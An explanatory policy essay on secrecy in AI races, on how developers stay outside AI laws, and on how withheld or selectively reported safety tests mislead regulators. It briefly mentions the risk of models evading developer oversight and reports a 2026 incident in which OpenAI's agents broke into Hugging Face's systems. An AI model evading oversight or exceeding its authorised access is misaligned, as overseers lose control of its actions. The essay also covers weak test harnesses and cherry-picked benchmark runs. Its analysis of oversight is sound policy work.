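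The practical advice depends on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. Early in the nuclear race, for example, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the US could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take.

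Emery-Xu, Park and Trager drew partly on the view, common in 2023, that human-level AI was decades away, and so warned governments not to race because of hype. If a developer can predict how much better its next AI system will be from the computing power it buys, the race is probably more decisive than they assumed. In that case, their model of the race gives less support for openness about capabilities. In a plain-language summary of the work, they warn against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

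### Racing against an imagined rival

In both models, teams that lack information about their rivals still know how likely each level of capability is, so they don't systematically overestimate them. Governments often have overestimated their rivals, and in a close race that mistake is dangerous. In the 2013 model with e = 1, a leader that knows its margin is 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. If it wrongly believes its margin is 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk is 90%.

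American scientists misjudged Germany's atomic bomb effort in the Second World War. Their fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as the US was moving from research to production. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project that same year, according to the essay *Are you really in a race?* German physicists also grew more worried about an American bomb, Plokhy recounts in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, and Werner Heisenberg, the key figure in the German project, worried most.

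The Americans accepted alarming risks while building the bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The calculations showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test, according to Emery-Xu et al. Albert Einstein, who had encouraged the project, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

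Better information may not have stopped the project once it was under way. By November 1944, the scientific head of the American mission investigating the German programme had concluded that the Germans had made almost no progress. The physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos when he learned that the Germans had given up, but few of his colleagues followed. The time to correct the mistake was probably 1942, before the US had built the factories.

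In the 1950s the Soviet Union deliberately exaggerated its missile strength. Premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the US would give up a race it seemed to be losing. The US Air Force already expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the US built its own as fast as it could. When the US discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the US had more than 1,000. An AI developer that exaggerates its benchmark results could similarly provoke its rivals to speed up.

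Emery-Xu and colleagues also give cases that favour secrecy. The Soviet Union revealed its lead by launching the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and the US sped up its own programme and launched a satellite less than four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. The argument has to treat South Africa as close to the leading nuclear powers, which is a stretch, and the missile case shows how many weapons the US built, not how carefully it built them.

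Experimental evidence on how people act when they fall behind is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their position in the race affected the choice. They chose the unsafe option less often when it carried a high risk to themselves, but many still chose it. These results count against the theory's hopeful prediction that a team will concede if it knows it is behind. If the team doesn't concede, it is dangerous whether its information is true or false.

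### What developers can keep from each other

In both models, the race is safest when developers don't know their own capabilities, but real developers do know them. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably defend assuming such ignorance, on the grounds that researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Developers now test their models extensively, and they need to. Refusing to find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon would be unsafe, even though it would preserve the kind of ignorance that makes the race safest in theory.

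In practice, developers can share some facts privately and make others public. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that the results of dangerous-capability tests tend to track a model's overall ability. Publishing them could show competitors that they are falling behind, and they might then sacrifice safety to catch up. The developer could avoid this by giving the results only to a regulator. The race models don't count against doing so, because a regulator isn't a competitor.

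Secrecy may also fail to keep information from rivals. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes 43 role-playing games in which participants acted as governments and AI companies. Players stole model weights or research secrets in nearly every game. Those playing companies typically stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. If real races go this way, rivals will know a good deal about each other and regulators will know much less, which combines the dangers of publicity with those of poor oversight. The evidence is weak because it relies on three facilitators' memories, and players may steal more freely than real companies would.

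A bigger limitation of the 2013 model is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can slow down in return for another doing so. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. When teams can respond to each other over time, information may also deter a team from speeding up, because its rival could see this and retaliate.

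### Hidden models in a longer race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if all his competitors paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two companies could slow down without anyone enforcing it.

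In the model, each company chooses how fast to advance its AI and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. Whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, the companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Both can hold their speed to that of safety research if each expects the other to start racing once it discovers cheating.

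Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. A company that cheats can now build up a lead before its rival reacts. There are three possible results:

- If the risk of disaster is low, the companies race however short the delay is.
- If the risk is high, they can keep to a safe pace however long the delay is, because racing is too dangerous even for a company that nobody catches.
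- In between, they can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is below a certain maximum.

The longest tolerable delay is sensitive to the level of risk. Suppose that profits grow at rate 2 with a company's own capability and shrink at rate 1 with its rival's, that the discount rate is 3, that safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, and that the risk is constant whenever models are ahead of safety research. If the risk is 0.6 per unit of time, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.09 units. If the risk is 0.9, it is about 0.61 units, or about seven times as long. The units are arbitrary, but the ratio suggests that companies that take the danger seriously can tolerate far more secrecy. Coe and Vaynman's condition follows the same logic, since the chance of detection that a deal needs depends on how much a cheater stands to gain.

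Transparency can make a race safer, but more of it doesn't always help. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models companies that cannot restart once they stop. If each learns very slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until a disaster occurs, because stopping alone achieves nothing. If news travels fast enough, both eventually stop. But companies may also suspect that their rival is irrational and will never stop. When they have moderate trust in each other, somewhat faster news can then make the race more dangerous, because each company would rather wait to see the other stop first. Stopping early becomes attractive again only when news travels faster still.

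*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a US–China race would itself encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work together on essential safety research. If hidden models in turn make it harder to slow down, a race could become more difficult to stop the longer it runs.

### Moratoria and signals of restraint

Under a moratorium, each state needs to know that the other has stopped, but it may not need to know which of them was ahead. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The model assumes that both states know the gap between them.

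Suppose the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on the preprint's scale). If the states are evenly matched, a mutual pause is stable as long as a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad for each of them as a safe victory would be good. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time, it will be willing to pause, but the other will join only if a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The weaker state would almost certainly lose a safe race, so it has little to lose by taking risks.

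Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier, but they don't model it. Their payoffs support the conjecture in at least one case. If the gap stays the same but each state thinks it equally likely to be the leader or the laggard, a pause is stable even when a catastrophe is only about 0.7 times as bad as a safe victory is good. This is because each state has to consider that racing might cause a catastrophe in a contest it would have won safely.

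This is probably the best argument for secrecy in an agreement between rivals. It supports hiding how capable each side is while both sides prove that they have stopped. It works less well for an agreement to keep to a safe pace, because a model's capability is then the evidence of whether its developer has complied.

States may also fear what a rival would do after winning. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a US that is on course to get AI powerful enough to overwhelm other countries. Its adversaries might attack first to prevent this. To avoid such a war, the US could try to convince them that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. A bare promise is cheap, so the US would have to back it with some kind of cost:

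- Sunk costs, which it pays now whatever it does later.
- Installment costs, which it pays in the future whatever it does.
- Tied hands, where it pays only if it breaks its promise, for example through a damaged reputation.
- Reducible costs, which it pays now and recovers by keeping its promise, for example by placing assets in escrow.

Sunk and installment costs are very weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because an aggressive US would accept them too. It would gain even more than a peaceful US from avoiding an attack until it was strong enough to dominate other countries. The other two can change what the US wants to do later, but only if the penalty is larger than the gain from domination, which could be enormous. A country's intentions can also change when it gets new leaders or gains that much power.

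Adversaries need less reassurance the more they doubt that AI can give anyone such an advantage, that the US is close to getting it, or that the US would use it against them. A state that wants to calm its rivals therefore has some reason not to advertise its progress.

Patell and Guest also discuss a stronger guarantee, in which the US builds only AI systems that can't or won't help it to overwhelm others. This would reassure adversaries only if they believed that the systems they know about have these limits and that the US has no other powerful systems hidden from them. To rule out a secret data centre, they might have to track large amounts of computing power inside the US.

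## How developers stay outside agreements and laws

Developers can often avoid scrutiny without breaking any rule. They can decline to join an agreement, keep a model in-house, stay below a size threshold, or rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient. These options are often easier than running a secret project, which has to stay hidden for years and can lead to punishment if anyone finds it.

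How well developers can stay outside agreements and laws depends mostly on the wording of four laws: the EU's AI Act and three US state statutes. Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

All three states cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Law firms disagree about whether New York also sets a minimum compute cost. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a minimum of $100 million, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' thresholds "materially identical". New York amended its law after passing it, which may explain the difference.

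Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But developers there don't need a safety framework until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU's safety duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, according to Secure Privacy's *GPAI Compliance EU AI Act*. Its lighter documentation duties start at about 10²³, according to a guide for providers by SAIG.

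| Law | Developers covered | Models covered | Unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers anywhere that place a general-purpose model on the EU market | About 10²³ operations for basic duties, 10²⁵ for safety duties | Yes, if the developer later sells the model in the EU; disputed if it never does |
| California SB 53 | Anyone who trains a covered model; most safety duties need revenue above $500 million | Above 10²⁶ | Partly: large developers manage internal risks and send the state summaries, but publish no report until release |
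| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same revenue test for the heavier duties | Above 10²⁶, possibly with $100 million in compute costs | Probably partly: the risks it covers include those from development and internal use |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same revenue test for the heavier duties | Above 10²⁶ | Partly: frameworks cover extensive internal use, but public reports come with release |

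### Staying out altogether

A company that doesn't sign a voluntary agreement breaks no rule. DeepSeek, Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft all train models, but none was among the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026, and the accord has no penalty for not signing.

Laws are harder to avoid than agreements because they usually apply wherever the customers are. A US developer that sells a model in the EU has to follow the EU's AI Act. It can lawfully avoid the Act by giving up that market, and Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider* advises US companies that want to do this to exclude EU use in their contracts. Giving up the market is expensive for a company like OpenAI but might cost a developer with few European customers very little.

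Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which effectively means every major frontier developer in the world. It is less clear whether Illinois could enforce its law against a Chinese company with no American staff or assets.

A developer with no customers can much more easily stay outside agreements and laws. Safe Superintelligence is the best-known example. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 and said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product.

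Suppose such a company trained a model above 10²⁶ operations in California. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, shows how few duties it would have:

- It would not need a safety framework or have to send the state summaries of internal risks, because it has less than $500 million in revenue.
- It would not have to publish a transparency report, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to a third party.
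- It would have to report critical safety incidents, and it could not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The revenue of affiliates counts too, so a rich parent company can't escape by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary. But affiliates are companies under common control, so the revenue of an ordinary investor with a minority stake doesn't count.

A spending test would close this gap better than a revenue test, since a developer can train a huge model without selling anything, but it still has to pay for chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposes one in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law. The test would cover developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

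A federal law would also leave some developers with fewer duties than before if it overrode the state laws and had narrower thresholds. Anthropic's draft bill, which the company confirmed in October 2026, would override some of the state laws. Another developer's blueprint would copy the three state laws into federal law and then block the states from regulating, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). ARI would let the states go further than the federal minimum.

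These agreements and laws do not bind a developer in a state that has adopted none of them. Other states can try to persuade that state or pressure it through trade and chip exports.

### Keeping a model in-house

Many publication duties begin at release, so a developer can lawfully avoid them by using a model only inside the company. California's law partly closes this gap by requiring a large developer's framework to address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

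The public sees none of these summaries. California's legislators removed internal-use risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements shortly before passing it, according to the committee analysis in California Compute's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025). The statute also doesn't specify what a summary must contain or separately require developers to tell the state that a new internal model exists.

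The EU's law doesn't explicitly mention internal deployment. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), a developer that later sells a model in the EU has duties throughout the model's lifecycle, which the European Commission takes to begin with the large pre-training run. Lawyers disagree about whether these duties apply if the developer never sells the model. A model's legal status during training can therefore depend on whether its developer later decides to sell it.

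The most detailed argument that the Act can bind a provider that never sells its model comes from Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In outline:

1. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service in the EU, and its definition of this includes supplying a system "for own use". A developer that gives staff in its Paris office an unreleased coding agent has arguably done that.
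2. A general-purpose model is different from a system, and the Act covers it only once the provider places it on the market. But under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has placed the model on the market too.
3. To get much use out of an internal model, a developer has to connect it to code, tools and computing power. This makes it part of a system, so the Act would cover most of the internal models that matter.

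The Act also covers a system that runs abroad if someone uses its output in the EU. It would therefore still apply to a developer that moved its computers to another country if European staff used the results.

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. Weil reads this as generally excluding purely internal models from the Act. Freshfields lists use for internal processes among the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, but Weil finds the same exemption in the Commission's guidance.

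A lot depends on the meaning of "essential". If a model writes much of the code for a company's next commercial product, a regulator could plausibly call it essential to that product. That argument is much harder to make against a company that sells nothing, because it has no product for the model to be essential to.

Two exemptions for research could also weaken Pistillo's argument. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system enters service, and nobody has settled exactly which activities that includes. It also doesn't apply to systems or models that a provider develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A developer could claim that its internal research model qualifies for this second exemption.

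Pistillo answers that the Act treats research aimed at products differently from scientific research. He borrows a test from the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions and in quantities below one tonne a year. On this reading, training a small model to study how deception arises would be exempt, but using a model to improve the company's training methods would not. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect, since some scientific research, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is very large. EU data protection law also treats privately funded research as scientific.

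Relying on a preamble is also a problem because, under EU law, its recitals can help to interpret an article but can't override it. Pistillo uses this rule to reject a reading of another recital that would widen the research exemption. Opponents could use the same rule against him, because the relevant article mentions putting *systems* into service but, for general-purpose *models*, mentions only placing them on the market.

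His overall reading is reasonable, but a cautious regulator might not want to base its first big case on it. The question has become more pressing since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and an internal-only model had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) discusses the incident and argues that unreleased models may fall under the Act. EU legislators could settle the question by explicitly adding internal use to the Act. ARI's blueprint for the US does this by defining "deployment" to include both internal and external use.

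### When models do the research

As AI models do more of their developers' research, a company can recoup the cost of its best model by using it to build the next one, so it loses less by never selling that model. If the model is never sold, outsiders get no chance to test it.

If AI speeds up research, the same delay before release also hides more progress. Suppose a developer's staff start using each model six months before the public can. If AI assistance doubles the pace of research, those six months contain as much progress as a year did before. An agreement based on what rivals have released would then be based on more outdated information, even though no developer had become more secretive.

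Companies expect to automate AI research soon. OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028, Pistillo notes. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal by its own measurements, although people still set the research priorities. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the start of a feedback loop, while others see fairly mundane tools in a process that humans still drive.

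Regulators need information from developers to find out which of these views is right. In October 2026, ARI proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal came out while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

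ARI's August blueprint already included a duty of this kind. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports with figures an auditor could check and an account of how much human oversight remained. They would report any material change within four business days. The government would publish only a combined annual report and could order an examination if something looked wrong.

The reports would be hard to interpret. A company can easily count the share of its code that AI wrote, but that share is a poor measure of how much faster its research is going, and companies might count it differently.

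Some researchers want oversight to cover more of what companies do internally. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards should cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, expects that California will have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

### Falling below a threshold

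A developer can lawfully avoid a compute threshold by training a smaller model, and as training methods improve, it may not have to give up any capability to do so. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today and better methods cut that by two-thirds each year. In one year it would take 10²⁶ operations, which is no longer above the state threshold. In four years it would take about 4 × 10²⁴, which is also below the EU's threshold.

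At the same time, growing computing power brings more models above a fixed threshold. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring. Such a threshold could therefore end up covering many unremarkable models while missing some dangerous ones.

A compute threshold remains a decent way to find the frontier, since the leading developers will probably keep training larger models. It's a worse way to find every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because such a model is just as dangerous when it takes little compute to train.

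California's law counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, so splitting the work into stages doesn't lower the total. But the law's definition doesn't mention the computing power that another model uses to generate training data. A developer could train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one and count only the small model's own training.

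The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, though AI companies can change a good deal within a year. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 therefore doesn't take on a large developer's duties until January 2028.

Regular revision would help with most of this. California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Legislators would still have to adopt the changes. ARI would let the regulator adjust the compute threshold itself and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. A capability-based definition would track the danger more closely, but a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. The regulator would also depend more on test results, which developers can influence.

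### Rewriting the promise

A company can also stay in an agreement but change what it has promised. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026. Earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pausing development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to reports that month by Semafor and Transformer.

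Anthropic justified its new policy by saying that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. The policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Anthropic's argument has some merit. If a careful company stops and its competitors don't, it gives up its influence over how the technology develops and may not reduce the danger at all. But the new condition makes a pause depend on how far ahead the company is, and its competitors may be hiding their best models. A developer that can't see those models can nearly always find reasons to believe its competitors are close behind, and outsiders will struggle to dispute this because they know even less.

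No law prohibits a company from weakening a voluntary policy. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish any material change to its required framework, with a justification, within 30 days, and it can't mislead the public about whether it is following the framework. The public can therefore see when a developer weakens its framework, but the law doesn't prevent the change, and the state can't reject a justification as inadequate.

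ARI wants to stop developers from revising their safety commitments "at will". A regulator would set minimum standards for every framework and update them regularly. It could relax a technical requirement as safety research improved, but never in a way that lowered the public's safety margin.

One drawback of this ratchet is that some companies would probably promise less, because the regulator would draw on what developers had already promised or shown to be feasible. A company that published an ambitious commitment might find it made permanently compulsory. This drawback may be acceptable, since a promise is worth little if the company can drop it when keeping it becomes difficult.

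### The case for not publishing

Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. A detailed description of a training method can help a competitor even if nobody steals the model, and a description of security measures can help a thief. California's law allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

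The strongest reason to restrict a model is to prevent misuse. Anthropic limited Mythos to vetted partners for this reason, and to give defenders time to adapt, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. A wider release would have made the model easier for outsiders to study, but also easier for criminals to use.

Competition is a less sympathetic but probably very common reason. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that developers became more secretive about training data to gain an advantage and avoid legal liability. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of that data, but as of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one that followed the official template.

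Blankvoort and his co-authors reviewed five summaries by other developers, and four of them passed. Small open-source teams had written passing summaries, so the work itself can't be the main obstacle for a large company. But those teams had less to lose by disclosing, because they publish most of their methods anyway. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had stayed out of informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

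A regulator can still receive such information in confidence, as long as the regulator can protect it. In California, only officials who specifically need internal-use reports can see them. Still, any office that holds the secrets of several leading developers will be an attractive target for spies.

### The unpublished US testing framework

Governments can be secretive about oversight too. In August 2026 Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for the voluntary testing of frontier models. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, criticised this in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He argued that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the government uses, which "trusted partners" get early access to models, or what reasoning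 lies behind the results.

Londoño accepts that the government should keep some details secret, such as anything that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but he sees no good reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its developer had friends in the administration. They have the same problem when the government blocks a model. ARI, which usually wants much more regulation than Cato does, also complains that the administration has been blocking releases based on unspecified criteria.

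Keeping the exact test questions secret can be reasonable, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. That wouldn't justify hiding who has to take the tests or what they are meant to measure.

The secrecy also makes American test results less useful in an international agreement. If US officials told their Chinese counterparts that a model had passed, the Chinese officials would not know what the tests were or whether anyone had tested the developer's most capable internal model.

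## How withheld or misstated test results distort oversight

Officials who are told that a model passed its safety tests are usually getting the developer's summary of tests that the developer chose and ran. A result can become false or incomplete at several points in that process.

### From a test to a regulator's decision

Take a test of whether a model can break into computer networks. Its result reaches a regulator in roughly six steps:

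1. The developer picks a version of the model and decides whether to switch off its safeguards for the test.
2. It picks the tasks and the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and determines what tools and memory the model has.
3. It runs the test and decides what counts as a success.
4. It compares the score with the threshold that triggers extra safeguards under its safety framework.
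5. It chooses which results to put in the system card, the launch announcement and any confidential report.
6. The regulator reads the report and decides whether to accept it, ask for more or step in.

The developer controls the first five steps. If it lied outright, it would usually do so at step 5, and the lie would contradict its own records. If it instead uses a weak harness at step 2, the model scores poorly and stays under the threshold, and the developer can report that result truthfully. To prove bad faith, an investigator would have to show that the developer knew of a better harness.

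Errors can also come from the public benchmarks that developers use alongside their own tests. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether a model can write code that fixes real bugs reported in open-source projects. OpenAI produced a cleaned-up version in 2024, partly because programming ability helped determine a risk level in its safety framework. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company wanted to avoid underestimating or overestimating models in important risk categories.

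### Reasons to score low and reasons to score high

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. A model that can complete 60% of them but scores 40% goes on sale without those safeguards. The developer saves time and money, and the public bears a risk it doesn't know about.

Companies can attract investment by overstating what their AI can do. Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, counts 51 AI-related securities class actions over five years, a significant majority of which alleged that companies had overstated or misrepresented their AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over AI claims that it said they couldn't substantiate. Lawsuits don't prove the allegations in them, and the two advisers were selling financial advice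 rather than training frontier models, but a developer trying to raise billions of dollars has the same incentive to exaggerate. An inflated claim may also push rivals to speed up, as Khrushchev's missile boasts did, or lead a regulator with few testers to assign them to the wrong model.

A developer may want to show its customers a high capability score and its regulator a low one. The same skills often produce both scores, which gives the regulator some protection. A company that advertises the best programming model in the world will struggle to argue that the model is bad at hacking. The regulator has no such protection against false claims about good behaviour, such as how reliably a model stays within its instructions. Customers and regulators both want to hear that the model behaves well, so the developer has a reason to exaggerate to both.

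### Why silence doesn't give developers away

In theory, a developer should gain nothing by hiding a bad result. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that if buyers can check what sellers claim, they will treat silence as bad news. Imagine that models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each developer knows its own:

1. If every developer stays silent, buyers assume that each model is average, at 50.
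2. Developers with scores above 50 can do better by publishing, so they publish.
3. Buyers realise that the silent developers are all below 50 and now assume an average of 25. Everyone above 25 publishes.
4. The assumed score for silence falls to 12.5, then 6.25 and so on, until only the developer of the worst model has no reason to publish.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) states that rational consumers draw a "worst-case" inference from silence. Economists use the term unravelling for the process in which companies disclose even mediocre results to avoid that inference. If this happened with AI, regulators would hardly need disclosure laws.

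Unravelling stops early when publishing harms the developer. If the harm is equivalent to losing 10 points, the process stops at a score of 20. A developer that scores 20 ends up with 10 whether it publishes or joins the silent developers, whose scores average 10. A fifth of developers therefore stay silent. If the harm is equivalent to losing 30 points, three-fifths do. For AI developers, the harms include lawsuits and giving away details that help competitors.

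Buyers also need to know that the developer has a result to hide. If half of all developers never ran the test and nobody can tell which half, a developer that publishes nothing may have no result to publish. Any developer with a score below about 41 then does better by keeping quiet, even if publishing is free. A developer that expects a bad result can also skip the test and truthfully say that it has nothing to report.

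Two other conditions are more clearly unmet. Outsiders often can't check a claim because they can't rerun a test on an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. Buyers may also care little whether the claim is true. A company choosing a programming assistant wants good code, and it doesn't pay for the damage if someone else uses the same model to attack a hospital.

Market pressure has not led every developer to disclose. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave five of eight developers a D or D+ for risk assessment, and it was still urging DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish system cards and basic model evaluations.

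Most developers disclose some information. According to *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), AI suppliers can highlight good benchmark results while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. The paper compares this to voluntary nutrition labels, which makers of healthy food tend to use and makers of unhealthy food often omit. If a developer publishes forty test results, the omission of another is much harder to notice than a missing system card.

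Theory also gives a reason to doubt that unravelling would last. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models firms whose disclosure costs differ. In the model, full disclosure depends on buyers assigning the lowest possible value to any silent firm, a belief they never have to test because no firm is silent. The paper proves that whenever an outcome with some silence is also possible, full disclosure fails a standard check on whether such beliefs are reasonable. Roughly, some firms could credibly explain that they are silent because disclosure is expensive, and buyers would have to stop assuming the worst.

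A regulator could treat a missing result as a failed test, which buyers don't do, and require the strictest safeguards until the developer reports. That would remove most of the benefit of withholding results, but it would give a developer with a dangerous model a stronger reason to lie about them.

### What a "safe" report is worth

Suppose one model in five is above a danger level, and the developers of safe models all report truthfully. Among 100 models, 80 are safe and 20 are dangerous. The value of a "safe" report depends on how many of those 20 also get one:

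| Dangerous models reported as safe | "Safe" reports per 100 models | Of which dangerous | Chance that a "safe" model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 86 | 6 | 7% |
| 90% | 98 | 18 | 18% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Without a report, a regulator would estimate a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If developers report all safe models and 90% of dangerous ones as safe, a "safe" report lowers that estimate only to about 18%, so the regulator learns almost nothing from it.

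Misstated test results harm honest developers. Suppose the regulator orders an expensive inspection whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. It can accept "safe" reports as long as fewer than about 44% of dangerous models are reported as safe. Above that level, it has to inspect everybody, and a developer that tested carefully and reported truthfully is treated the same as one that made up its results. Careful testing costs money, so some developers will probably do less of it.

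The table's figures also apply when developers are honest but their tests miss dangerous models. If the tests miss 30% of them, a model reported as safe still has a 7% chance of being dangerous. The regulator faces the same risk but needs a different remedy, because fines for false statements don't improve a bad test.

A developer can repeat a test and report only the result it likes, which falls between lying and honest error. If a dangerous model passes a noisy test 30% of the time, and the developer runs the test six times independently, the model has an 88% chance of passing at least once. By publishing a single pass, the developer can move from close to the second row of the table to close to the third without stating anything false.

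Some developers have selected results in a similar way on Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, a public leaderboard where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several variants privately and withdraw scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the top score would on average be about two standard deviations above the variant's true level. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality too, so luck would explain only part of the top score.

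### When the tested model isn't the released one

Llama 4 is the best-documented case of a published result that didn't match the product. In April 2025, Meta promoted its Maverick model's second-place ranking on LMArena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the ranked version was an "experimental chat version". It tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, and it dropped to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. The standard version, which people could download, ranked 32nd.

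Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The leaderboard's rules didn't expressly forbid custom versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena answered that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions.

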